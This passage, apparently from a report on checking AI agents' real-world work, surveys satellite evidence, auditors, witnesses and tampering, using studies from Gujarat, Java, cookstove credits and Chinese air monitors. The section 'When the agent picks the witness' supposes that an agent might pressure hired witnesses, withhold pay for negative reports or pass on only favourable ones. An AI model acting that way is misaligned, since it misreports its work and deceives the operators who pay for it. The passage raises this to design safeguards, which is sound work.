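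To estimate the map's accuracy, they compared it with labels for 21,752 sample locations. Those labels came from people. Thirteen experts looked at a 10-metre square at each location, mostly in images with pixels smaller than a metre. They also consulted older images and nearby street-level photographs, and then decided whether the square was forest. Weighted to represent the world's land area, the comparison came out like this (rounding puts some totals off by 0.1):

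| | Experts: not forest | Experts: forest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map: not forest | 64.0% | 2.5% | 66.4% |
| Map: forest | 6.0% | 27.5% | 33.6% |
| Total | 70.0% | 30.0% | 100% |

The map and the experts agree on 91.5% of the land. Of the land the map shows as forest, 18% is something else (6.0 out of 33.6), which is called commission error. The map also misses about 8% of the real forest (2.5 out of 30.0), which is called omission error. Because commission errors cover more land than omission errors, counting the map's forest pixels overstates the area of forest. Commission error is about 25% in Africa and half that in Asia, while omission error ranges from under 3% in Russia to 25% in Oceania.

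"Real forest" here means what an expert judged to be forest from other images. A second group, mostly from outside the European Commission's research centre, relabelled 4,000 of the locations and agreed with the first group 92.8% of the time, barely more often than the map did. This figure somewhat understates how often experts agree, because the second group received every location the first group was unsure about. Even so, some of the map's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

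Ground measurements are a stronger test. In *Accuracy Assessment of the Preliminary Global Forest*, NCASI, a research body for the forest industry, used national field plots to check a related EU map of forest types. It found that the map's accuracy was inconsistent and concluded that the map was usable for a first screening but possibly not for deciding whether a forest had been degraded. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but the method is sound.

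The mistakes affect tree growers most. About a fifth of the sample locations with trees in agricultural use appeared on the map as forest. When Bourgoin and colleagues compared their mapped forest with maps of probable plantations, the overlap was 6% for cocoa, 7% for oil palm and 31% for rubber. A buyer who treated every farm on mapped forest as newly cleared would wrongly reject many growers who had planted long before 2020.

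These figures are for the map's second version. The same team's *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (2026) presents a third version, which is more accurate and gives a total forest area much closer to the UN's figure.

### Fishing boats that broadcast no position

Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). These broadcasts are a kind of self-report, and a captain can switch them off or falsify them. Paolo and colleagues compared them with radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. The images covered only about 15% of the ocean, but more than 75% of industrial activity at sea takes place there.

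Their software looked for pixels much brighter than the sea around them. A pixel with brightness $x$ counted as a possible vessel if

$$x > \mu + n\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding water and $n$ is a threshold. The satellites' images changed over the years, so the team had to reset $n$ several times, from 14 at first to as high as 24, to keep detecting small vessels at the same rate. Because the method was simple, they could rerun it on the whole archive whenever they adjusted it. The argument's claim about re-examining old images holds up well here.

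A second program removed false detections and estimated each vessel's length. The team trained it on about 12,000 examples that three people had labelled independently, keeping only the labels they were confident of. Human analysts also verified the labels in *xView3-SAR* (2022), a public collection of 991 radar images for training such software, because AIS can't identify ships that don't use it.

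The team then matched 23.1 million detections against 53 billion AIS positions. A matching rule that was too strict would have overcounted untracked ships, and one that was too loose would have undercounted them. To set the rule, the team calculated that about 17 million vessels with AIS should have appeared in the images, and chose the rule that gave that many matches.

They concluded that between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. Off the western coast of North Korea they found the densest fishing in the world at the time, about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Fishing there peaked each May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and almost none of it had appeared on earlier maps.

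Vessels that are "not publicly tracked" may be operating legally, since some countries don't require AIS on all vessels and satellites receive the signals poorly in parts of Asia. The software inferred "fishing" from a vessel's length and its surroundings, such as the depth of the sea and the distance to port. No one saw nets in the water. The software was right for about 90% of test vessels, but those vessels broadcast AIS, and the untracked ones may differ. The range of 72% to 76% comes from varying the assumed share of fishing vessels among the untracked ones.

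Even a good estimate for a fleet may be of little use for checking one boat. The radar method detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but its detection rate fell steeply for smaller ones. If a 30-metre boat was where its captain claimed, there is still about a one in five chance that the radar missed it. If the image does show a boat there, it doesn't identify it. The study also left out the first kilometre from shore, and its filters removed boats that stayed anchored for a long time.

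Kroodsma and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, combined the two sources to estimate how many vessels neither had detected. They found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia, Kiribati and northern Réunion, which shows that radar can also clear people of suspicion.

In 2025, two teams used the same radar dataset to study marine protected areas and reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues detected industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Two thirds of the detections were of untracked vessels. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found very little unauthorised fishing, about one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, a ninth of the density in unprotected waters.

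The two studies differ in what they counted as protected. According to Beckwith, in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*, Seguin's team looked at 6,021 areas of all kinds, including some protected mainly on paper, while Raynor's team looked at 455 whose rules ban industrial fishing outright. An operator who asked an agent whether protected waters were free of fishing could get a yes or a no, depending on which list of protected areas the agent used.

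### Methane from oil and gas fields

A satellite with a suitable spectrometer can estimate how much methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, is in the air below it. Methane is invisible to ordinary cameras but absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. For years, governments have mostly estimated leaks from oil and gas fields by multiplying figures such as the number of wells by standard emission factors, instead of measuring the leaks.

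MethaneSAT, an $88 million satellite, was designed to measure whole oil and gas basins, including the many small leaks that other satellites miss. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports that its owner, the Environmental Defense Fund, lost contact with it in June 2025 after about a year of measurements. By then it had covered 45 producing regions accounting for half of the world's onshore oil and gas.

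Overall, MethaneSAT's team measured emissions 50% higher than two widely used inventories. Emissions were three times the inventory figure in basins where gas makes up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30% below it in basins that produce mostly oil. The comparison shows that the standard emission factors are poor, but it doesn't show that any particular company filed a false report, because the inventories are not simply a sum of companies' own measurements.

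Such a comparison can be inconclusive, as in the dispute over the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. Gizmodo reports that a US senator took the mismatch between MethaneSAT's data and the US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory as a sign of significant unreported emissions. The agency replied that the satellite's measurements cover a different period from any it has published. Emissions can change from year to year, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is an error in the inventory. MethaneSAT is independent of the oil companies, but it belongs to an environmental group that campaigns for tighter rules. An agent's operator should ask who pays for the analysis as well as who owns the satellite.

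Other satellites are used to find single large leaks and trace them to a site. Carbon Mapper, a non-profit organisation, leads the partnership behind two of them, Tanager-1 and Tanager-2. Tanager-2 was launched on 1 October 2026, and Schmeisser and Gordon (2026) report in *The More We Look, the More We Find* that it was already taking images by early November. They expect more observation to raise estimates of global emissions. The rocket that launched Tanager-2 also carried two satellites for the Canadian company GHGSat, bringing the number that one manufacturer has built for it to 13, according to Pollution Online's *SFL Missions Inc. Confirms Successful Deployment* (2026).

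GHGSat's present satellites can detect leaks from about 100 kg an hour. *GHGSat second-generation satellite to spot smaller methane leaks* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the next generation should detect leaks from 50 kg an hour, with a first launch in early 2028. Until then, a site that leaks 80 kg an hour around the clock, or about 700 tonnes a year, could pass this check every time. Small sources matter, too. In the producing areas of eight large US basins, MethaneSAT's team traced 40% of emissions to areas with less than 7% of the output.

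Satellite coverage is uneven even for large methane leaks. UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 10 Largest Persistent Methane Plumes in 2025* notes that satellites observed some sites many times and others only a few times. To qualify for its list, a site needed at least three detected plumes, and plumes in at least half of its satellite observations. Some sites with extremely high emissions missed the list because too few satellites had passed over them.

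Methane satellites have one advantage over forest maps. A test team can release a metered amount of gas and compare it with what the satellite's analysts report, so nobody has to label an image by eye. Heath (2026), in *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*, reports good results from recent testing. Analysts can still differ, and Data Foundation's *Methane Plume Detection and Quantification on Intercomparison Analysis* (2026) gave several teams identical satellite measurements to compare their interpretations.

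Detecting a methane leak doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. By June 2026 the UN Environment Programme's alert system had sent more than 5,000 alerts, according to Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reports that only 13% led to any response from the government or company responsible. Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their alerts, the programme's worldwide goal for 2030.

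California, which runs its own satellite programme, had helped to resolve 50 large methane leaks by October 2026, 30 of them at landfills. Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026), which draws on the governor's office, also reports that the federal government plans to drop a rule requiring oil and gas companies to respond to qualifying reports from outsiders. An operator checking its own agent's work has more reason to act on an alert, but somebody still has to receive it and have the authority to send a person to look.

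### Malawi's drought insurance

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer founded by African governments. The policy was parametric, meaning it paid according to a calculated index rather than an assessment of actual losses. The insurer's software, Africa RiskView, used satellite rainfall data and assumptions about farming to estimate how the drought would affect crops, and then how many people would suffer. If that number was high enough, the policy would pay. Such a scheme ought to be quick and hard to manipulate, and an operator might set up a similar one to pay an agent automatically.

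Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds* puts the premium for Malawi's drought insurance at $4.7 million. The rains failed, and in April 2016 the government declared a national emergency. *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report from the development charity ActionAid, says that 6.7 million people were short of food. But the policy paid nothing, because the software used to assess the drought had calculated that it affected few people.

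The government's estimate was so much higher that the insurer investigated. African Risk Capacity (2016) first compared the satellite rainfall data with Malawi's rain gauges and found that they agreed. The software had also calculated correctly. The insurer and Malawian researchers then surveyed households and found the mistake. The software's calculation was based on maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. The timing of the rain that season was especially bad for the faster crop.

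Once the crop was corrected, the same rainfall data indicated a disaster, and in November the insurer announced a payment of about $8.1 million. The policy relied on rainfall data, but a satellite index of how green the fields were might have detected the failing maize earlier.

The satellite's independence didn't help, because the mistaken assumption came from the ground. Malawi had customised the software with the insurer, whose chairman later said the insurer needed to check such national data more carefully. ActionAid blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process. According to VOA, the insurer rejected those findings but said the policy had covered a crop that most farmers turned out not to grow.

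The payment came about seven months after the emergency began and amounted to roughly $1.20 for each person short of food. In an evaluation, the British foreign and development ministry (FCDO) judged it late and marginal compared with the need.

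## Statements by people: declarations, witnesses and auditors

Malawi's insurer found its mistake by asking farmers what they had planted. Their answers were human attestations, which are statements by identifiable people that something is true, with or without a photo or document. An operator can get attestations about an agent's work from four kinds of people, who differ in what they know and who pays them.

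| Who makes the statement | What they usually know | Who pays them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party that did the work | The most, including what went wrong | The customer, once the work is done | Dan Nelson's email about the corn |
| A hired witness | What is visible on one visit | Whoever wants the answer | A stranger who photographs the field |
| A professional auditor | How to measure, and what the rules require | Often the firm under audit | An engineer who samples a factory's waste water |
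| The affected community | What happens there from day to day | Usually nobody | Villagers who will use a new road |

Human witnesses have several advantages. A witness may notice damage that nobody asked about, such as a broken fence, and can judge whether the work is good enough for its purpose. If a report looks odd, the operator can ring the witness about it. Witnesses also have a reason to be careful, because one who lies can lose a licence, a job or a lawsuit.

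All of this assumes that the witness looked properly and wants to report what they saw. Economists have tested that assumption in two large experiments, on factories in India and village roads in Indonesia. The people under inspection were managers and officials, so applying the results to AI agents requires extrapolation.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and report to the factory and the regulator. The scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false figures.

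In practice, hardly anyone trusted the reports. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, and plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 on average. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and left 240 of them, chosen at random, under the usual rules. For the other 233 they made four changes:

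- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual rules. The auditors of these plants had no reason to expect the visits. The results for particles in chimney smoke were especially bad. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. They found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. The auditors had also reported some plants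 as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit is cheaper than documenting a very low one.

Across all the pollutants, the study's estimates work out like this:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Assigned auditor, central payment, re-checks | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

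If the re-checks are accurate, auditors wrongly passed at least 65% of the readings that were over the limit (28.8 out of 44.3) under the usual rules, and at least 14% under the new rules. Both figures are minimums because any false fails would have narrowed the gap between the audits and the re-checks. The re-checks aren't a perfect standard, since a plant's pollution can change in ten days.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not chosen the firm, so the new rules did not work by attracting more honest firms.

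Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The bonus for accuracy came a year after the rest, which gives a hint. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as it began. The formula behind the bonus compared the auditor's reading $a_p$ for each pollutant $p$ with the re-check reading $b_p$, and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of the re-checks:

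$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}$$

It then averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants, and took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose figures all matched the re-checks would score zero. But because the differences keep their sign, an auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could also score close to zero. An operator who adapts this method should average the absolute differences instead.

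About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit. Plants seem to have responded to more honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

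The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the usual rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of all readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, to 0.11. The researchers had good reasons to think the high readings were real. They also point out that the experiment lasted only two years, and that the colleges doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

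### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

Development agencies have often hoped that residents would inspect local projects better than outside auditors, who soon leave. Residents can watch the work every day and have to live with the result. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared the two kinds of inspector in 608 villages on Java, each of which was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The projects cost about $8,900 on average.

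To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in every finished road and calculate how much material it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the road's estimated cost with the spending in the village's accounts. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

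A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told a random group of villages that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. This reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

Nearly 20% of spending was still missing in those villages. The auditors reported problems in 90% of them, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without a receipt, which may look suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. Voters may have been a bigger threat. The audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing there. So holding people responsible can work, but only if someone is able and willing to penalize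 them.

The audits also give a rough test of how well people judge quality. Olken's engineers had filled in the auditors' checklist for the same roads a few weeks or months earlier. Among villages in the same subdistrict, a road that the auditors scored one standard deviation higher for construction scored only 0.11 standard deviations higher with the engineers. An inspector can see the surface of a road but has to dig to find out how thick the rock is. The two teams agreed somewhat better on the paperwork (0.27), and only the auditors' paperwork score was related to how much money was missing.

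The audits may have moved some of the corruption elsewhere, much as truckers sped up once a device logged their hours. The auditors did not check who got work, and relatives of the head of a project were 14 percentage points more likely to have a paid job on the road if the village faced an audit. Across all households, 30% had such a job. Olken found some signs that the jobs were favours, though the relatives might have been better workers.

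In another part of the experiment, Olken tried to get ordinary villagers to do the checking. Officials had to account for the money at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head usually decides who gets one. Olken sent 300 or 500 invitations per meeting, and attendance rose by about 40%. In some villages the invitations included an anonymous comment form, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting.

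Neither method clearly reduced the total amount missing. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the cost. Officials typically stole wages by getting people to work for nothing and then billing the project for their labour. A villager who exposed this might get paid, but no individual was owed the missing materials, such as gravel.

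The villagers concentrated on wages, but this doesn't seem to be because they knew more about them. Their suspicions of corruption were correlated with inflated prices for materials, but almost unrelated to missing wages or missing materials. People who used the road every day apparently didn't notice that it was too thin. This suggests that witnesses can't be expected to notice everything, although a shortage of rock under the surface is harder to spot than a broken fence.

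The comment forms worked better when the village leadership had no part in handing them out. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took the forms home, though not every version of the estimate was statistically significant. It didn't fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The heads had probably given the forms to their friends, since the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing.

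Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and reached a more hopeful conclusion about villagers. They found that the invitations and forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in audited villages. Villagers may have left the checking to the auditors. The researchers chose this comparison after the experiment, so the result needs to be confirmed by a new one. If it holds, an operator who adds an auditor where neighbours are already attentive may gain less than expected.

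### Questions about cookstoves

Interviews are useful for things that happen out of sight, such as what people do in their own kitchens. Sellers of carbon credits have relied heavily on interviews. A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. Many projects earn credits by giving households stoves that burn less wood or charcoal, then asking them whether they use the stoves.

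In one common method, an interviewer asks whether the household has used the new stove in the past week or month. A "yes" earns credits as if the household had used it for all its cooking for one or two years, with a discount if the household also admits to using the old one. The interviewer works for the project, and people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. They may also misremember.

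Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024), in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, compared 51 projects in 25 countries with published research on similar stoves:

| | Projects' surveys | Published research |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves still in use | 86% | 58% |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 98% | 52% |
| Meals in which the old stove is also used | 2% | 68% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough idea of the combined error. The projects' surveys imply that households given a stove cooked about 84% of their meals on it, nearly three times the roughly 30% implied by the research. The research covered different households, so the comparison can't show that any particular family gave a false answer.

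The published research also relied partly on interviews, but its interviewers were trained, had no connection to the project, returned often, and checked the answers against photographs, field tests or stove monitors. Interviewing people seems to be less of a problem than who interviews them and the practice of accepting one answer as evidence for two years of cooking.

In some cookstove projects, staff weigh a household's fuel over several days, which gives better data than asking a single question. However, the family may use the new stove more while staff are there, so Gill-Wiehl and colleagues reduced the stove use measured this way by up to 53% in their own calculations.

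They estimated that the projects had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. Survey answers explain only part of this, and the biggest error was in estimating how much of the wood came from forests that were not growing back. Projects that metered fuel or tracked its sales in every household received an estimated 1.5 times as many credits as they should have, though they also used different stoves and fuels. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting*, a reply from people who work on cookstoves, Roth, Masera and colleagues (2024) agreed that many projects were receiving too many credits.

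U.S. prosecutors allege that survey results were altered after collection at C-Quest Capital, which was one of the largest developers of carbon-credit projects. According to *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 indicated only about half the savings the company had expected. Its chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, called this a "disaster for us" in an email. Prosecutors allege that Newcombe and two colleagues then agreed to change the results and had an outsider fill in false survey forms to match.

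They also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt missing and broken stoves in the sample, then reported them as working. An honest inspector who visited those homes later would have found working stoves. Preventing this would have required keeping the list of sampled homes secret from the company until the inspector arrived.

Households in the Malawi and Zambia surveys apparently answered honestly, and their answers alarmed C-Quest. The alleged fraud happened after the interviews and before the results reached the body that issued the credits, while C-Quest held the forms. An agent that collects witness statements and summarises them for its operator is in a similar position.

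The case was partly resolved in October 2024. The chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was cooperating with prosecutors. They charged Newcombe and the company's head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami, with fraud, which was unproven at that stage. The US commodities regulator, the CFTC, opened a separate civil case against Newcombe with its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). Prosecutors decided not to charge the company because it had reported the misconduct itself, cooperated, and agreed to give up the excess credits. Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025) reports that the company also agreed to pay a $1 million civil penalty. Verra, which runs a carbon credit registry, cancelled five million credits it had issued to C-Quest, according to Keating's *Verra cancels five million 'overissued'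 cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*.

The argument for human witnesses assumes that people can be held responsible, and here they could be. But the charges came about three years after the alleged changes, and the sums were large enough to interest federal prosecutors. Few people would go to court over something worth as little as a photograph of a cornfield.

### People hired by agents

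An AI agent can now hire someone to take that photograph. RentAHuman is an online marketplace, launched on 1 February 2026, where agents book people for jobs that need a body. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how a booking works:

1. A developer connects an agent to the site, for example through the Model Context Protocol.
2. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It either messages one of them or posts a job, which the site calls a bounty, for people to apply for.
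3. The site holds the payment in escrow, so that neither side has the money while the work is under way.
4. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photograph with a time stamp or location tag.
5. The agent reviews the proof. If it accepts it, the site releases the money automatically.

By March, the site had about 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 open jobs. A co-founder said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. For twelve listings that asked people to check or scout something, the median was $10. These figures are offers, and most of the listings had not led to a finished job.

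Only 37 of the 303 listings (12%) had the status "completed", and 35 of those had no record of a worker being hired. Whoever posts a job can close it by hand, so the status isn't evidence that anyone did the work. Some of the agents' customers may have got what they wanted without the site recording it, but an operator couldn't tell from the status.

The photograph, called "proof of presence", comes in most jobs from the person who did the work and wants to be paid for it. It is therefore the worker's own declaration with a picture attached, not a separate witness's account. Software reviews the photograph and may accept unclear pictures too easily, as the judges of robot videos did.

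Responsibility is also hard to assign. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who signed up for the site, points out that an AI agent is not a legal person. An unpaid worker's contract might be with the developer, the company that owns the account, or the site. The same uncertainty could make it harder to take legal action against a worker who submits false proof. Such action would rarely be worthwhile for a $25 job anyway, so the practical penalty is probably a bad rating or a closed account.

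### The delivery photo that AI generated

In late December 2025 Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, posted two pictures of a front door on X. One was a real photograph. The other showed the order at the door, and a driver for the delivery company DoorDash had submitted it as proof of delivery. Hobart said the driver had marked the order as delivered immediately after accepting it and that the driver's picture was AI-generated. DoorDash removed the driver's account.

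A delivery photo used to be decent evidence because the easiest way to get one was to go to the door. People could always fake one with editing software, but it was hardly worth the effort for a single meal. An image generator needs only a description or an old picture of the door, and takes seconds. Hobart suspected the driver had found a picture from an earlier delivery in the app.

One case doesn't show how common this is, but a verifier should infer less from a plausible picture now that someone who never left home can produce one. A time stamp or location tag adds little if it comes from a phone the worker controls. A device signature would help against generated files, but not against a photograph of a screen.

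Some operators may ask for something unpredictable in the picture, such as a handwritten code. That stops a worker from reusing an old photograph unaltered, but an image generator can add a code too. A better test is to ask for a fact that the operator already knows and the worker can learn only on site, such as the serial number on a pump. A worker who gets it right has probably been there, or knows someone who has, but may still not have repaired the pump.

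DoorDash's customer could catch the fake by opening the door. Customers know whether a delivery arrived and have a reason to complain if it didn't, much like the Javanese villagers who were owed wages. Many tasks have no such person. If an agent in New York pays someone to photograph a plot of land in Iowa, there may be nobody there to contradict the picture.

### When the agent picks the witness

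An operator could have the agent hire a second person to check the first person's work. No one has measured how honest such witnesses are, so any comparison with Gujarat's auditors is an inference from human firms. The arrangement is similar, though, because the agent chooses the witness, decides whether the report is acceptable and releases the money. A witness who hopes for more bookings has a reason to send the answer that the agent seems likely to accept. A fee of $10 or $25 may not cover the drive to the field, just as the usual price of an audit in Gujarat did not cover the measurements.

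An agent's goal may give it a reason to seek a favourable answer. A factory manager in Gujarat stood to lose money from an honest report. An agent has no such stake by nature, but its developer may have trained it to finish tasks, or its operator may judge it by how many it completes. It might then word the request as "confirm that the field is planted", and withhold payment from a witness who reports bare soil, on the grounds that the job was not "successful". It could also hire five witnesses and pass on only the most encouraging report. Treating each negative report as a failed task and trying again could have the same effect, even if the agent didn't intend to deceive anyone.

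Suppose, as before, that agents finish 95% of their tasks and that the witness passes 98% of the finished ones. If the witness also passes 65% of the unfinished ones, the minimum rate for auditors under Gujarat's usual rules, about 3.4% of the tasks that pass are undone. With no check, 5% would be undone, so the operator would be paying for very little improvement. If the witness passes 14% of the unfinished tasks, the minimum under the new rules, the undone share of passes drops to about 0.7%.

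The remedies carry over fairly easily. The operator, or a service that the agent doesn't control, can draw the witness at random from people nearby and pay the same fee whatever the answer is. It can send a second person, unannounced, to repeat some of the visits, and pay more to witnesses whose reports that person confirms. The witness should send the report straight to the operator, so that the agent never holds the only copy. A neutral request, such as "photograph the whole plot and describe what is growing", avoids revealing which answer would favor the agent.

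## Tampering when payment depends on the reading

Tampering means changing what a sensor or witness reports without changing the fact reported on. A witness tampers by reporting that an unplanted field is planted because the agent seems to want that answer. People can also tamper with a sensor to produce the same false report. But an operator who finds a misleading record shouldn't assume that someone tampered with it.

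Some records contain accidental errors, such as the assumption about slow-growing maize that kept Malawi's drought insurance from paying. Other records mislead even though every reading in them is correct, because someone has left out the readings that would cost them money. This selective silence is hard to challenge because monitors do break down and files do go missing.

Checking who benefits can help distinguish honest errors from tampering. Honest errors should favour the payer and the payee about equally often, so if wrong or missing readings mostly help one side, that side may be causing them. It may also be benefiting by chance from a fault it has little reason to report. The remedy depends on the cause, since recalibration can correct a sensor that drifts but not one that goes offline whenever its readings would hurt one side.

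The best measurements of sensors going silent or being tampered with come from air pollution monitoring, where the suspects are local officials. An agent's sensors would have many of the same weak points as the officials' monitors, but how often officials cheated is weak evidence of how often agents will.

### Reported pollution when China automated its monitors

As part of its "war on pollution", China introduced automatic air monitoring to counter suspected tampering at the local level. Cities made the switch on different days, which gave economists a way to measure what had gone on before. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to ten thousandths of a millimetre across, just before and just after each switch. If $y_t$ is the reported level $t$ days after the switch, they were estimating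 the jump

$$\tau = \lim_{t \to 0^+} E[y_t] - \lim_{t \to 0^-} E[y_t]$$

If reported pollution jumps on the day a city automates its monitors, the cause is probably a change in reporting, since weather and traffic are unlikely to change the air abruptly on that same day. Across 654 comparisons of readings before and after automation, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

The jumps were widespread. According to the American Economic Association, reported pollution rose in more than 70% of cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33 of them. The average rise was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre.

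A new instrument can also give higher readings than an old one without anyone having cheated, but this would be unlikely to happen mainly in poor places. An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in cities with lower incomes. Residents seem to have believed the old figures, because online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation.

Automatic stations still need somebody to run them. In another reform, China transferred control of monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms selected by the central government. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then started buying more from the firms that monitored them. A firm's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%, according to the paper's slides. After these contracts, the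 stations' reported levels of PM2.5, a finer kind of particle, fell by 6%, while satellite measurements of the same pollution didn't change.

This closely resembles Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors, except that here the money came through other business. It doesn't show that any particular firm sold its readings. The 6% drop is much smaller than the 35% jump. The two figures cover different pollutants and periods, but they fit the idea that automation made cheating harder without ending it.

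### Monitors that stopped on bad days

In the United States, many local governments run the monitors that determine whether their own area meets air-quality standards. They could avoid a bad reading by turning a monitor off. This is hard to investigate because nobody knows what the monitor would have recorded during that time.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, used governments' own pollution forecasts to look for deliberate monitor shutdowns. Counties issue public alerts when they expect the air to be bad. If monitors fail at random, they should fail about as often on alert days as on other days. The team first tested a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that people suspected had been deliberately taken offline during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days.

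They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country. At the usual 5% threshold, about 65 of those would look suspicious by chance, so the team used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved like the one in Jersey City. Some of these clusters may have an innocent explanation, such as hot weather that worsens the air and breaks equipment.

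The damage from missing readings like these depends on what the payment or penalty is based on. Suppose a working monitor would record a pollution level of 60 on 30 alert days a year and 20 on the other 335, for an average of 23.3. If it misses only a third of the alert days, the average drops to 22.3, a change that is easy to miss, but the number of recorded alert days falls from 30 to 20. A contract that pays by the number of alert days is therefore far more exposed than one that pays by the average.

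Mu and colleagues assessed two remedies, filling the gaps with estimates and measuring from satellites. An AI agent's operator could more simply decide beforehand what a missing record means. Sending someone to check blank stretches on a planter's map is probably fairer than paying for all of them, which would reward farmers for withholding records, or rejecting all of them, which would punish farmers with a weak mobile signal. Checking also removes most of the benefit of withholding records.

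### Two warm evenings at a Paris airport

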